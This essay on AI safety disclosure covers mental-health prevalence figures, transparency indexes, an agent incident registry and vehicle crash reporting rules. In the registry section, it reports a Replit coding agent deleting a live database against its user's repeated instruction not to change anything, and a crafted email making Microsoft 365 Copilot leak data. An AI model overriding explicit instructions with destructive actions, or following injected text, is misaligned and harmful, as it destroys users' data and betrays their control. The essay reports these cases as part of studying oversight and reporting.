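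|---|---|---|---|
| Psychosis, mania and other severe symptoms | 39% | 27% to 92% | 65% |
| Self-harm and suicide | 52% | 77% to 91% | 65% |
| Emotional reliance | 42% | 50% to 97% | About 80% |

OpenAI put the largest range, 65–80%, at the top of its announcement. The clinicians' results look much weaker, but they compare the updated model with the older GPT-4o, while the other two columns compare it with an earlier version of GPT-5. The clinicians also rated responses to difficult conversations rather than a sample of ordinary traffic.

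The clinicians' disagreements could also have hidden part of the improvement. Suppose each clinician misjudged 15% of responses at random. Two of them would then agree about 75% of the time, within the 71–77% range that OpenAI reported. If the true share of undesired responses fell from 40% to 10%, the clinicians would see a fall from 43% to 22%, so a real cut of 75% would look like a cut of 49%. This explanation works only if the disagreements were mistakes, but clinicians may sincerely disagree about how a chatbot should treat someone in crisis, in which case there is no single true rate.

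OpenAI had already deployed the updated model when it published the data, so publication did not cause the update. Deaths, lawsuits and letters from state attorneys general had put pressure on the company before then. In the announcement, OpenAI also promised to add emotional reliance and mental health emergencies other than suicide to the standard tests it runs before releasing a model. A public promise is easier to enforce than a private plan because outsiders can look for the results at each release.

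### Demands for regular reports

Steven Adler, OpenAI's former head of product safety, responded that week in a New York Times essay, which the Indian newspaper DT Next reprinted as *Moral hazard*. Adler proposed that OpenAI publish regular reports on mental health risks, perhaps every quarter, as YouTube, Meta and Reddit already do for other kinds of safety data. Adler argued that without earlier figures for comparison, users could not tell whether matters had improved.

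That is true of the prevalence figures, but OpenAI did compare the responses of its old and new models. It reported a 65% cut in noncompliant responses without giving a starting rate, so the rate could have fallen from 20% to 7%, or from 2% to 0.7%.

Georgetown Law (2025), a response written by former officials, criticized OpenAI's method as well as the lack of a schedule. It objected that OpenAI had not explained why it chose these categories and left out others, such as substance abuse. It also said OpenAI gave too little detail on how it identified problematic conversations, and questioned whether the clinicians OpenAI consulted could influence the company when safety conflicted with revenue.

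The first objection is only partly fair. OpenAI said it began with psychosis and mania because they are relatively common emergencies and tend to be severe, and that its work on suicide already covered the most acute form of depression. But it gave no reason for leaving out substance abuse. The complaint about method is stronger, because small errors in detection can greatly change a figure as low as 0.07%.

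Adler and the Georgetown researchers both wanted figures that people could follow over time, but OpenAI warned that later measurements "may not be directly comparable to past ones". If OpenAI reported 0.15% one year and 0.20% the next, after improving its detector, readers could not tell whether more users were in distress or the detector was catching more cases. OpenAI could solve this by running the old and new detectors on the same week of conversations and publishing both results.

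Quarterly reports would also need large samples. To reliably detect a fall from 0.15% to 0.12% of users, OpenAI would have to examine conversations from about 235,000 users each quarter. An automated detector could easily do this for a product of ChatGPT's size. Clinicians could not read that many conversations, but they could check a small sample of those the detector flagged and a larger sample of those it did not.

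Georgetown Law went further than Adler and asked for safety data in real time. For rare problems, this would probably be less useful than a quarterly report because daily figures would fluctuate and companies would have no time to correct false alarms. Some of its other requests are more practical, such as publishing summary statistics on complaints, keeping a public log of incidents and fixes, and reporting how long each response took. Complaints are a useful check because they don't depend on the company's detector, although many people in crisis will never file one.

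### What OpenAI published next

Platformer hoped OpenAI would update the figures within six months or a year, but more than a year later the company does not appear to have done so. OpenAI's February post, *An update on our mental health-related work* (2026), describes new tests that simulate long conversations and announces more safety features, but contains no prevalence figures. The post also discusses the lawsuits over ChatGPT and users' mental health, which give the company a reason to be careful about what it publishes.

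OpenAI reported that ChatGPT had more than 900 million weekly users in February and more than one billion in September. If 0.15% of users still show signs of suicidal planning or intent, the number who do so each week has risen from 1.2 million to 1.5 million. The rate would have to fall to 0.12% to keep the number at 1.2 million.

OpenAI can publish data regularly when it wants to. Its *How ChatGPT adoption has expanded* (2026) draws on a public data series about how often people use ChatGPT, what they use it for and where they live. Distress is much harder to measure than usage, but the company had already built the detectors it used for the October figures.

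OpenAI has instead published more tests. *Introducing MentalHealthBench* (2026) presents a benchmark, developed with more than 80 licensed experts, that covers everyday mental health conversations as well as emergencies. The benchmark is open, so other companies can run it and outsiders can compare the results. It can't measure how many of ChatGPT's users are in distress or how often the deployed product fails them.

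OpenAI and Anthropic privately gave Transluce, an organization that tests AI models, anonymized information about how people seek mental health support from their chatbots. Transluce used it to make its simulated conversations more realistic. Transluce found that newer models respond significantly better to users in obvious crisis, which is consistent with OpenAI's claim of improvement but does not confirm its percentages.

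On May 7, 2026, OpenAI began rolling out Trusted Contact, which lets an adult name someone for ChatGPT to notify if the user seems to be at serious risk of self-harm. The feature builds on the parental alerts that OpenAI introduced in September 2025, before it published the October figures. When the figures came out, Johannes Heidecke, the company's head of safety systems, told Platformer that OpenAI was already exploring easier ways to message an emergency contact. The figures and the criticism that followed may have made this work more urgent.

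Trusted Contact could also produce better data. Trained reviewers help decide whether a conversation is serious enough to notify someone. If OpenAI records their decisions, it can estimate the automated system's precision, which is the share of its flags that reviewers confirm. Estimating recall would require reviewers to look at conversations the system had not flagged as well.

OpenAI next published usage figures for teenagers. *OpenAI says teens use ChatGPT for under 15 minutes a day* (Geo News, 2026), a Reuters story carried on October 7, reports that teens spent less than 15 minutes a day on ChatGPT on average, though an average can hide much heavier use by some teens. Fewer than 2% used it for more than three hours straight.

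OpenAI reported that when ChatGPT reminded teens to take a break, they took one or ended the chat within five minutes in nearly half of conversations. The company presented this as a sign that its safeguards work, but many of those conversations would have ended within five minutes anyway. If 40% of all conversations with a reminder would have ended that soon without it, the reminder made a difference in fewer than 10%. OpenAI could measure the effect by randomly withholding some reminders and comparing how soon the conversations end.

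The same day, the Youth AI Safety Institute's *ChatGPT for Teens Risk Assessment* reported that parents received no alerts when testers explicitly discussed suicidal thoughts, self-harm or disordered eating on more than a dozen new accounts. OpenAI replied that alerts can take hours to become active after a parent links an account, so much of the testing may have finished too early. The testers answered that some accounts had been linked for long enough. Tests this small can reveal a fault without showing how many families it affects. OpenAI could make that easier to estimate by publishing how many serious conversations on linked accounts led to an alert and how long parents waited for it.

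## Outside audits of what AI firms leave unpublished

Outside researchers rarely see a company's approval logs or internal incident records. Two recent indexes instead record which facts companies publish, and a new registry collects incidents that have become public. None of the three is strictly an audit, because the researchers had no access to the companies' internal data.

### Scores for disclosure

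*The 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index* (Wan, Klyman and colleagues, 2025) scored 13 developers of large general-purpose models on 100 indicators. Each indicator is an item a company could disclose, such as the energy it used for training or its policy on protecting whistleblowers, and sufficient disclosure earns one point. Two researchers scored every item independently, agreed on 89.4% of the 1,300 scores, and settled the rest by discussion. Companies could then respond or disclose more.

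The average score was 41 out of 100, and the median was 35. IBM scored 95, Writer 72 and AI21 Labs 66. Among the companies with the best-known chatbots, Anthropic scored 46, Google 41, OpenAI 35, Meta 31 and xAI 14. The top three all sell mainly to businesses, which have more reason to ask questions because they take on some of a model's risks when they build it into their own products. Amazon also sells its models mainly to businesses but scored only 39, so this can't be the whole explanation.

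Companies disclosed much more about their rules and protections than about what happens once people use their models.

| Topic | Examples of what the indicators ask for | Average | Anthropic | Google | OpenAI |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Usage data | Amount and types of use | 25% | 60% | 0% | 20% |
| Impact | Number of users, largest business customers | 29% | 29% | 29% | 14% |
| Risks | Results of risk tests before release | 32% | 60% | 20% | 60% |
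| Model mitigations | Safeguards added in training, and how well they work | 37% | 80% | 40% | 80% |
| Post-deployment monitoring | Procedures for reporting misuse and security incidents | 43% | 57% | 43% | 71% |
| Acceptable use policy | Prohibited uses, how often the company enforces its rules | 69% | 100% | 80% | 60% |
| Downstream mitigations | Protections for businesses that build on the model | 75% | 100% | 100% | 100% |

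The companies published safety results less often than results that help sell a model. Twelve of the 13 published tests of what their models can do, but only four published risk tests when they released the model, and only three published evidence that their safeguards work.

A company could earn every point for post-deployment monitoring without publishing an incident rate. Most of the monitoring indicators cover procedures, such as whether the company pays outsiders to find flaws. Statistics on how often a company enforces its usage policy come closest to an oversight metric, and they are worth one point. No indicator covers approval rates or catch rates.

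The scores for usage data can also mislead. Writer scored 100% and IBM 80%, although no company published detailed statistics on how much people use its main model. A company can earn some points by explaining that it lacks the information and naming who has it, and Writer and IBM both disclosed that their business customers tell them little about how they use the models. OpenAI got no points for its figures on distressed ChatGPT users because they matched no indicator, which Wan and colleagues acknowledge in a footnote.

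### The effect of being scored

The average score rose from 37 in 2023 to 58 in 2024, then fell to 41 in 2025. The fall exaggerates how much companies cut back on disclosure. For the 2025 edition, the researchers wrote 55 new indicators, kept only nine, and changed 36, making several of those stricter. They also added four companies, which averaged about 22. Without them, the average would have been 49.

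Some companies did become less open about the same subjects. OpenAI named Microsoft Azure as its computing provider in 2024 but did not name one in 2025. It had also described how human reviewers and automated systems enforced its usage policy for GPT-4, but disclosed much less about enforcement for its later model o3. The share of contacted companies that agreed to submit reports also fell, from 74% in 2024 to 30% in 2025, according to the project's summary page, Stanford CRFM's *The Foundation Model Transparency Index* (2025).

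Companies clearly disclosed some information because they were asked. In their reports for the 2024 index, they published new information on an average of 16.6 indicators each. In 2025, eight of the 13 companies disclosed how they protect their models from theft. An earlier study had found that 11 of 16 companies had published nothing about this by the end of 2024. The two samples differ, but Wan and colleagues report that their project led some companies to disclose new information on the subject.

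Whether a low score makes a company more open is much less clear. The seven companies that wrote their own reports in 2025 averaged 54, while the six whose reports the researchers compiled averaged 25. Part of this gap exists because companies can reveal things that outsiders couldn't find. But the companies that wrote their own reports were probably more open to begin with, since they also scored higher on six items that anyone can check, such as whether a change log exists (4.6 points compared with 3.5).

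Five large developers, including OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, finished in the middle of the ranking. Wan and colleagues suspect that such companies want to avoid a particularly low score but gain little from a high one. If so, they have no reason to publish the most revealing figures first. A change log and statistics on policy enforcement earn one point each, and every company had published a change log. The new disclosures in 2024 mainly concerned human labor in training data, computing power and usage policies. A public ranking may therefore get companies to publish documents that embarrass nobody but do little to get them to publish miss rates.

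### Thirty AI agents

The other index covers agents, for which approval and oversight matter more. *The 2025 AI Agent Index* (Staufer, Feng and colleagues, 2026) catalogs 30 prominent agents as they stood on December 31, 2025. Twelve were chat products with tools, five worked mainly through a web browser and 13 were platforms for automating business tasks. The researchers looked for 45 facts about each agent in public sources and gave developers four weeks to correct the entries, but only four developers offered substantive comments. They did not test the agents or give them an overall score.

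The researchers found no information for 135 of the 240 safety entries (56%), compared with about 8% of the other entries. Developers had published no results from their own safety tests for 25 of the 30 agents, and 23 agents had no information about testing by anyone else. Only four agents had a safety document about the agent itself. For most of the chat products, developers relied on documents about the underlying model, which can't show how well an agent's permission requests or automated reviewer work. Developers of the business platforms mainly treated safety as a matter of compliance and data security.

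| Safety entries | Missing | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Business platforms | 69 of 104 | 66% |
| Browser agents | 24 of 40 | 60% |
| Chat products | 42 of 96 | 44% |

Developers documented their controls more often than their test results. They described a way to pause or stop 20 of the 30 agents. Four agents, from Alibaba, HubSpot, IBM and n8n, could act autonomously but had no documented way to stop them. Twelve either gave customers no way to monitor usage or only notified them at a usage limit. HubSpot's platform requires approval for actions by default, but agents that start automatically can run in the background without approval.

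A company can be very open about its models and much less open about its agents. IBM earned the highest score in the history of the Foundation Model Transparency Index, but its public documents did not explain how to stop its watsonx agent.

Claude Code was the only product with information in all eight safety categories, even though Anthropic had not yet published the approval rates for it that appeared in 2026. Staufer and colleagues recorded whether each agent asks for approval, but not how often users approve or what they miss, so a developer can have a complete entry without publishing that information.

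A blank entry means that the researchers found nothing, but they may have overlooked something. In the Foundation Model Transparency Index, for the six companies that did not write their own reports, an AI search tool found relevant information that the human researchers had missed on about 13 of the 100 indicators. Some of the 135 blanks may also be oversights, but errors of that size would not change the overall picture.

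The agent index can't show whether developers have become more open, because the 2024 edition recorded different facts and used broader criteria, which brought in agents from academic groups. There is also no good evidence that being listed changed what any developer published.

### How incidents come to light

Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026* (2026) notes that reports of AI incidents are increasing. This could mean that AI systems fail more often, that more people use them or that more people are looking for failures.

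Kumar, HN and colleagues (2026), in *The Agent Incident Registry*, tried to make incident reports more useful by recording how each case became public and whether anyone was harmed. They gathered 602 candidate reports from sources such as security advisories, court records and the press, and merged duplicates to leave 487 records. In one, a coding agent on the platform Replit reportedly deleted a live database after its user had repeatedly told it not to change anything. In another, researchers showed that a crafted email could make Microsoft 365 Copilot leak data. Many people would call this an incident too, although there was no documented harm to any customer.

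The registry contains four types of cases: attacks on products in use, failures with no attacker involved, flaws reported to the developer, and demonstrations by researchers. Of the 202 attacks and failures, 179 caused actual harm, compared with only five of the 285 reported flaws and demonstrations.

This difference can make autonomy look more dangerous, or human approval more effective, than the evidence supports. The next table covers the 336 records in which a generative AI agent itself took the action. Its last two columns combine Kumar and colleagues' counts for each route.

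| How independently the agent acted | Harmful cases, all records | Harmful cases, attacks and failures | Harmful cases, reported flaws and demonstrations |
|---|---|---|---|
| Assistant | 7 of 83 (8%) | 6 of 7 | 1 of 76 |
| Needed approval | 2 of 25 (8%) | 2 of 2 | 0 of 23 |
| Semi-autonomous | 40 of 169 (24%) | 40 of 52 | 0 of 117 |
| Fully autonomous | 32 of 59 (54%) | 30 of 33 | 2 of 26 |

At every level of autonomy, most attacks and failures involved harm, and almost no reported flaws or demonstrations did. Agents that needed approval look far safer than fully autonomous ones, with harm in 8% of records instead of 54%, mainly because attacks and failures make up only 8% of their records, compared with 56% for fully autonomous agents. If researchers published 59 more harmless demonstrations against fully autonomous agents, the 54% would fall to 27% without any agent becoming safer.

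Fully autonomous agents may still be more dangerous. Perhaps they appear in more failures because they fail more often, or because nobody is there to stop them. The registry can't show whether either explanation is right. It includes only two attacks or failures involving agents that needed approval, so it provides almost no evidence on whether approval works. When a user rejects a dangerous command, there is usually nothing for a journalist or security researcher to report. For 390 of the 487 records, the sources don't establish whether any safeguard worked.

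A few prolific publishers also strongly influence the totals. One independent research website was the first source for 75 of the 336 records, and none of those 75 involved actual harm. Excluding that website raises the share of records involving actual harm from 24% to 31%, and excluding the ten largest sources raises it to 40%.

The labels are open to some doubt because one person made or settled the initial ones, and the second reviewer could see them while checking. Kumar and colleagues also work for a company that sells security products for agents, which gives it an interest in how dangerous agents appear. They do, however, warn against using the registry to estimate failure rates or rank vendors.

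The registry is more useful for showing what safety tests leave out. Of the 487 cases, 92 involved no attacker, and 87 of those caused harm. InjecAgent, a widely known test of agents, consists of 1,054 cases, all of them prompt injection attacks. A company could publish an excellent score on such a test even if its agent repeatedly deleted customers' files by mistake.

### Minimum counts and true rates

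Public cases are an undercount, partly because companies monitored only some of their agents' activity (Lemieux and Abouzeid, *Deviant Machines*, 2026). OpenAI monitored 20% of samples in the training runs behind two cases it reported. In October 2026, an outside review by METR found gaps in OpenAI's monitoring, and the company then widened its coverage. If OpenAI reports more incidents next year, better monitoring may be the reason.

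How far a count of harmful sessions falls short of the true number depends on details that companies rarely publish. Suppose a company monitors a random 20% of its agents' sessions and finds ten harmful ones. The true number is around 50 if the monitor catches every harmful session it checks, and around 100 if it catches half. If the company instead chose sessions that seemed risky, neither estimate is valid.

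Outside researchers can show with confidence that a company has published nothing on a subject, or that it has stopped disclosing something it disclosed a year earlier. They can also show that a given kind of failure has happened at least a certain number of times. A regulator could use these findings to decide what information to request. But a customer choosing between two agents needs to know how often each one fails, and that requires someone to supply the total number of sessions.

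The registry lists two harmful cases in which the agent needed approval and 32 in which it was fully autonomous, but comparing the rates of harm requires the total number of sessions of each kind. If people had run 10 million sessions with approval and a billion fully autonomous ones, the known rate of harm would be about six times higher with approval. If the session numbers were reversed, it would be 1,600 times lower with approval. Companies can count sessions in their own products far more accurately than outsiders can estimate them.

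If a law made companies publish session totals, anyone could divide a minimum count of incidents by the total to get a minimum rate. Customers, journalists and researchers could supply the incidents, so a company could not improve its rate just by looking less hard for its own failures. It might still inflate the total by counting every short exchange as a session, so the law would have to define "session". Companies would also have to publish separate totals for sessions with approval and sessions under auto-approve, because a combined total could not be used to compare the rates of harm in each.

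Even then, products that attract more attention from researchers would tend to look worse. To get closer to true rates, a law would also have to require companies to report the incidents they detect themselves, the share of sessions they monitor and an estimate of how many incidents their monitoring misses. State incident reporting won't provide this, since it covers only the most serious cases and keeps individual reports confidential.

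## Compulsory reporting on automated vehicles

Self-driving cars are the longest-running case in which a government has made companies report both a count of events and the total needed to turn that count into a rate. From 2014, companies testing these cars on California's public roads had to report how many miles they drove and how often a person or the software switched off the automated driving. The state's Department of Motor Vehicles (DMV) published the results every year until it replaced the rule in 2026. A federal order has required companies to report crashes since 2021, but not mileage.

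Both sets of rules use levels of automation defined by SAE International, an engineering body. A Level 2 system, such as the driver-assistance features in cars Tesla sells to customers, steers and controls speed while a human driver supervises it constantly. A Level 3 car drives itself in some conditions but may prompt the driver to take over. Waymo's robotaxis are Level 4, so they need no driver within their permitted area and conditions.

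### Disengagements and the league table

The old California rule, *Reporting Disengagement of Autonomous Mode* in the California Code of Regulations, counted a disengagement when the technology detected a failure or when safety required the test driver to take control immediately. Each company's annual report listed the type of road, the cause and who initiated the switch for each disengagement, along with the miles each vehicle drove in autonomous mode each month.

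Only companies with testing permits had to file. The DMV's announcement of the 2025 figures, *Autonomous Vehicle Permit Holders in California Logged More Than 9 Million Test Miles* (2026), lists exclusions that include simulations, driving in other states, cars operating under deployment permits and any system below Level 3. Systems below Level 3 include the automation that most drivers supervise. Tesla reported no autonomous miles for 2018, according to TechYes' *California dmv self driving car disengagement report 2018*, although its customers were using Autopilot, its Level 2 system, on California roads.

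The exclusion of deployed cars mattered more as robotaxis spread. Waymo reported 3.3 million test miles in California for 2025. By June 2026, its cars had driven about 150 million miles without a human driver in Los Angeles and the San Francisco Bay Area, most of them presumably under its deployment permit and therefore outside the reports.

Companies and journalists soon used the number of miles driven per disengagement to track progress and rank companies. Waymo (2019) reported one disengagement per 11,017 miles for 2018, nearly twice the distance of the year before, and presented this as a sign that its cars were getting better. It added that disengagements could be a good thing when cars were learning to handle new territory. *Cruise, Waymo lead way in Calif. autonomous vehicle testing* (Crowe, 2021) ranked Waymo first with 29,945 miles per disengagement, just ahead of Cruise, General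 Motors' robotaxi company, with 28,520.

The DMV says the reports are not meant for comparing companies. Consumer Watchdog, an advocacy group, still used the 2025 figures to criticize Nuro, whose average fell from 2,044 miles per disengagement to 646. Nuro's cars may have become worse, moved to harder roads or had more cautious drivers, and the published rate does not distinguish between these causes.

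### How a cautious company looks worse

Suppose two companies test identical cars on identical roads for 100,000 miles each. Each company's cars get into 100 situations that look risky, and in 10 of them the car would crash if the driver didn't take over. The cautious company tells its drivers to take over whenever they have any doubt, and they do so all 100 times. The relaxed company tells its drivers to wait until the danger is obvious, and they take over 20 times, including in nine of the 10 situations where the car would crash.

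| | Takeovers | Miles per disengagement | Crashes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cautious company | 100 | 1,000 | 0 |
| Relaxed company | 20 | 5,000 | 1 |

The league table would put the relaxed company far ahead, even though it had the only crash. Its drivers had a catch rate of 90%, compared with 100% at the cautious company, but California never collected catch rates.

Drivers take over much more often than they need to. Google's self-driving project, which later became Waymo, reported in its first filing that its test drivers had chosen to take over 69 times. Its engineers studied these events and concluded that 13 would probably have ended in a crash otherwise, according to Automotive Fleet. A company that counted only the 13 would have reported about a fifth as many takeovers as one that counted all 69.

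The definition left room for either approach. The Robot Report observed that each company had to decide for itself what a disengagement was. Even the DMV, in its *Final Statement of Reasons* for the 2026 rules, described the old rule as covering any deactivation, including routine and precautionary ones, although the rule's text covered only failures and takeovers required for safety.

Companies could also improve their rate by choosing easier roads. Suppose a car needs help once every 20,000 miles on freeways and once every 1,000 miles in cities. A company that does 90% of its testing on freeways would report about 6,900 miles per disengagement. A company that does 90% of its testing in cities would report about 1,100.

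In a post quoted in Jalopnik's *Cruise CTO Says Safety Reporting For Self-Driving Cars Is Broken*, Cruise co-founder Kyle Vogt wrote that companies kept demonstration routes away from cyclists and pedestrians and restricted the cars' maneuvers to limit disengagements. This would be a plain case of Goodhart's law, but Vogt gave no figures. Cruise tested in San Francisco, so it had an interest in persuading people that easy miles shouldn't count.

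Waymo later turned against the metric too. Fenwick's *Autonomous Vehicle Reporting Data Is Driving AV Innovation Right Off the Road* quotes a tweet in which Waymo said the metric "does not provide relevant insights" into its technology. The arithmetic supports Waymo's criticism, although companies that dislike a reporting duty have an obvious reason to call it useless.

Brad Templeton, who writes about self-driving cars, raised a different objection in *California Is Collecting the 2019 Robocar Disengagement Reports. It Should Stop* (2019). He argued that the public needs to know whether the testing is safe, not how good the prototypes are. A company can test a bad prototype safely if its drivers are alert and quick to take over, but those takeovers count against it in the disengagement rate.

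### California's rules since April 2026

On April 28, 2026, the DMV replaced disengagement reports with several narrower ones. It concluded that the old reports had not given meaningful insight into safety, and noted that the industry collectively opposed expanding them and wanted other metrics. The DMV's memo to companies, *AV Reporting Requirements* (2026), sets out who must report what.

| Report | Testing with a driver | Driverless testing | Deployment |
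|---|---|---|---|
| Crashes | Within five days or monthly | Within five days or monthly | Within five days or monthly |
| Miles driven | Monthly | Monthly | Quarterly |
| System failures that made a person take over | Monthly | None | Quarterly, mainly Level 3 |
| Cars stuck in traffic | None | Monthly | Quarterly, Levels 4 and 5 |
| Hard braking | Monthly | Monthly | None |

Monthly reports began on August 26, and the first quarterly reports were due by September 30. Police can also send companies notices of traffic violations by their cars, and the companies must pass these notices on to the DMV. None of these rules apply to Level 2 systems, which are still exempt. The new rules don't change robotaxi companies' separate duties to the state's utilities commission, according to Covington's *California's New AV Rules Open Door to Heavy-Duty Deployment* (2026).

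The system failure report no longer penalizes a driver for taking over as a precaution. It also closes one loophole, because the DMV's *Order to Adopt* requires companies to report a failure regardless of what a later simulation predicts would have happened. But companies still have to judge what counts as a failure. Suppose every sensor works but the software misjudges a cyclist's speed, and the test driver brakes. The rule covers any "malfunction" that prevents the system from driving reliably, and a company could argue that a poor decision by the software is not a malfunction. The old rule would have counted this takeover if safety required it.

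The hard-braking report requires much less judgment. On roads with a speed limit of at least 35 mph, a company must report any braking in autonomous mode that exceeds 5 meters per second squared for at least half a second and slows the car by at least 3 meters per second (about 7 mph). A computer can apply this test to the car's data. But a company could lower its count by making the car brake more gently, which would be dangerous when a child runs into the road.

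Reports on stuck cars must include how long each car was stopped and whether the company tried remote assistance. The makers of driverless cars refused to tell Markey (2026), a US senator, how often remote staff intervene. The reports will show some of the help that people give these cars, but not help that keeps a car moving.

The new reporting sections require companies to send the data to the DMV but don't mention publication. The section on disengagements didn't mention it either, but the DMV published the disengagement reports every year.

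### Federal crash reports

The National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), the federal car safety regulator, issued its Standing General Order on June 29, 2021. The order required 108 companies to report some crashes within 24 hours, according to Inside Global Tech's *NHTSA Amends Standing General Order on Automated Vehicle Crash Reporting* (2021). A 2023 amendment set a five-day deadline for less serious crashes, as Walters and Watkins (2023) explain in *NHTSA Amends Standing General Order on Reporting ADS- and ADAS-Involved Crashes*.

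NHTSA relaxed the order in June 2025, though some people had expected the Trump administration to repeal it. Sidley's *NHTSA Announces New Policies to Promote Autonomous Vehicles* describes the new version as significantly easing some duties. These are the main thresholds in NHTSA's *Third Amended Standing General Order 2021-01* (2025).

| Result of the crash | Levels 3 to 5 | Level 2 |
|---|---|---|
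| Death, trip to hospital, airbag deployment, or a pedestrian or cyclist struck | Within five days | Within five days |
| Vehicle towed away, but none of the above | Within five days | No report |
| Damage likely to exceed $1,000, but none of the above | Monthly | No report |

A crash counts if the automation was on at any point in the 30 seconds before it. Without this rule, a company could avoid reporting a crash if its system handed control back to the driver a second before impact. A disclosure law for AI agents would need a similar rule, since an agent might start a destructive process and stop working before the damage occurs.

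The duty to report begins when a company learns of a crash from any source, so carmakers whose cars transmit data automatically will probably report more. Late or false reports can cost a company up to $27,874 a day, with a maximum of about $139 million for a related series of violations.

NHTSA publishes most of each report. Companies can claim confidentiality only for the software version, whether the car was operating in the conditions it was designed for, and the written description of the crash. The agency reasoned that the public can usually get the other information from police and existing crash databases.

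The order has a three-year term. California's new rules keep the June 2025 crash reporting requirements in force within the state even if NHTSA withdraws the order, so California would still have access to the information.

### Crashes without miles

The largest gap in the federal data is mileage. The Insurance Institute for Highway Safety (IIHS), a research group funded by insurers, tried to calculate crash rates from reports filed between 2021 and 2024. *Waymo's driverless cars crash less often than people* (2026) describes how IIHS researchers had to remove hundreds of duplicate records, then exclude about a quarter of the reported crashes because, for example, the automation was off or no real crash had occurred.

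That left 736 crashes. Many were trivial, because companies then had to report any damage. Human drivers leave about half of all crashes unreported, and the researchers judged that a typical person would have reported only 159 of the 736 to the police. Waymo accounted for 89 of these, Cruise for 50, and Zoox, Amazon's robotaxi company, for 10.

Only Waymo had published its driverless mileage. Its driverless cars had 64 of the 159 crashes and had driven about 50 million miles, a rate of 1.3 crashes per million miles. IIHS found this to be 68% below the rate for human drivers in the same places, which implies a human rate of about 4 per million. Zoox's 10 crashes would mean a rate of 10 per million if its cars had driven one million miles, and 1 per million if they had driven 10 million. The federal data alone therefore can't show whether Zoox's cars are much more dangerous than human drivers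 or much safer.

Without mileage data, researchers can still compare the mix of crash types. *Where ADS Crashes Differ* (2026) does this for driverless cars and human drivers, using reports from every company. This comparison can show that one type of crash makes up a smaller share of a company's total, but not whether its cars crash less often.

California's new mileage reports could supply much of the missing denominator for crashes in that state. Elsewhere, mileage remains voluntary.

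### Tesla's redactions

Tesla has claimed confidentiality for all three permitted items on almost every report about its driver-assistance systems. An analysis by Electrek, a news site that covers electric cars, found that Tesla had withheld the description in 99.9% of its reports. General Motors, Ford, Honda and Toyota withheld almost none. Electrek accepted that Tesla may have more crashes partly because its customers drive more miles with these systems.

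In testimony quoted in Torque News' *Tesla's 18 ADS Crash Reports All Contain Same 47 Words*, former NHTSA adviser Missy Cummings told Congress in 2023 that the redactions in public crash reports might cover more than genuine business secrets. Tesla has argued in court that rivals could use the redacted information to judge how well each version of its technology performs.

Tesla's argument is somewhat persuasive for the software version. Combined with mileage, the version would show whether an update had made the cars safer, which a competitor would like to know. Customers and researchers need the version for the same reason. Without it, outsiders can't tell whether a cluster of crashes came from software that Tesla has since fixed.

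The case for hiding crash descriptions is weaker. Tesla, for example, had reported 14 robotaxi crashes by February 2026, after about eight months of service in Austin, according to Bloomberg Government's *Tesla's Austin Robotaxis Report 14 Crashes in First Eight Months* (2026), but the public couldn't tell what had happened in them. Tesla later refiled its older robotaxi reports without the confidentiality claims, and Electrek counted 17 crashes from July 2025 to March 2026, all with a safety monitor in the car.

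At least two of these crashes happened while a person was driving the car remotely, according to Engadget's *New crash data highlights the slow progress of Tesla's robotaxis*. In one, the remote driver sped up, mounted a curb and hit a metal fence. Counting this crash against Tesla's software would have been wrong and would have hidden evidence about how well people supervise the cars.

Electrek had repeatedly criticized the redactions before Tesla refiled. Public pressure may have led Tesla to refile, but so may pressure from NHTSA, which can reject a claim of confidentiality. Tesla also wanted the public to trust its new service, which gave it its own reason to be more open.

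### Waymo's published crash rates

Waymo publishes its crash and mileage data together. According to Waymo, its cars had driven 271.3 million miles without a human driver by June 2026. They had 0.67 crashes with a reported injury per million miles, compared with 3.77 for human drivers, a reduction of 82%. The reduction was 95% for crashes causing serious injury or death.

Waymo's latest peer-reviewed comparison with human drivers, *Comparison of Waymo Rider-Only crash rates by crash type to human benchmarks* (Kusano et al., 2025), covers 56.7 million miles. It uses Waymo's federal reports for the company's crashes, and police and state records for human crashes and mileage, and compares the rates of 11 types of crash. Waymo's cars had 96% fewer injury crashes with other vehicles at intersections, 92% fewer with pedestrians and 82% fewer with cyclists.

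The lead researchers work for Waymo, so it matters how much outsiders can check. The crash counts come from reports that Waymo must file truthfully or face large fines, and Waymo lists which reports it used. The mileage comes from Waymo alone, but the company would have had to overstate it more than fivefold to make an equal injury rate look like an 82% reduction.

The human figures are less certain. Waymo adjusts its estimate of the human injury rate upward because an estimated 32% of injury crashes aren't reported to police. Without this adjustment, the human rate would be about 2.6 per million miles and Waymo's rate would still be 74% lower, so most of the gap doesn't come from the adjustment.

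The benchmark also varies greatly between cities. Waymo's injury rate is similar in San Francisco (0.67) and Phoenix (0.56), but the company estimates the human rate at 6.71 in San Francisco and only 1.95 in Phoenix. It therefore reports a 90% reduction in San Francisco and 71% in Phoenix. IIHS, which counted all crashes that people would normally report to the police, found a reduction of only 35% in San Francisco but 76% in Phoenix. The two analyses don't contradict each other, because they cover different crashes and periods, but the size of Waymo's advantage in a city depends on the comparison used.

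IIHS found an 81% reduction in injury crashes overall, close to Waymo's own result. IIHS's chief research officer appears on Waymo's website praising the company's openness, but IIHS also published the unfavorable San Francisco figure.

The theory of unraveling predicts that a company with good figures, such as Waymo, will publish them. Its rivals have stayed silent and have not been forced to follow. A customer might reasonably suspect that their rates are worse, but some may have driven too few miles to produce a convincing rate. At the human rate of 3.77 injury crashes per million miles, a company that had driven one million miles would expect about four, but chance alone could easily make the count one or eight.

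### Recalls, software fixes and lost permits

NHTSA uses the crash reports to look for patterns that may indicate a defect, which can lead to an investigation and a recall. A recall of self-driving software usually means a software update. In May 2024, the agency began investigating Waymo after its cars hit gates, chains and parked vehicles. Waymo had reported some of these crashes under the federal order. It updated its software, and in May 2025 it formally recalled about 1,200 cars over collisions with gates, chains and similar barriers.

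The reported data helped bring about this safety improvement, but publishing it probably contributed little. NHTSA would have received the same reports even if they had been secret, and it had the power to demand more information and order a recall. Waymo may also have fixed the problem without any investigation, since it knew about the crashes before NHTSA did.

Tesla's case separates the two effects more clearly, because NHTSA could read the company's crash descriptions and the public could not. In December 2023, Tesla recalled about two million cars to add stronger warnings for drivers who stopped paying attention while using Autopilot. Public scrutiny of the descriptions can't have caused that recall. NHTSA had begun its investigation in 2021 after crashes into parked emergency vehicles. It later opened another inquiry into whether the update worked, after cars that had received it crashed.

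NHTSA still uses individual reports this way. Tesla's *Request for Confidential Treatment* (2026) concerns its reply to the agency's request for data on eight crashes reported under the order. Tesla asked the agency not to release the material it had marked confidential, so the reports can lead to scrutiny that the public does not see.

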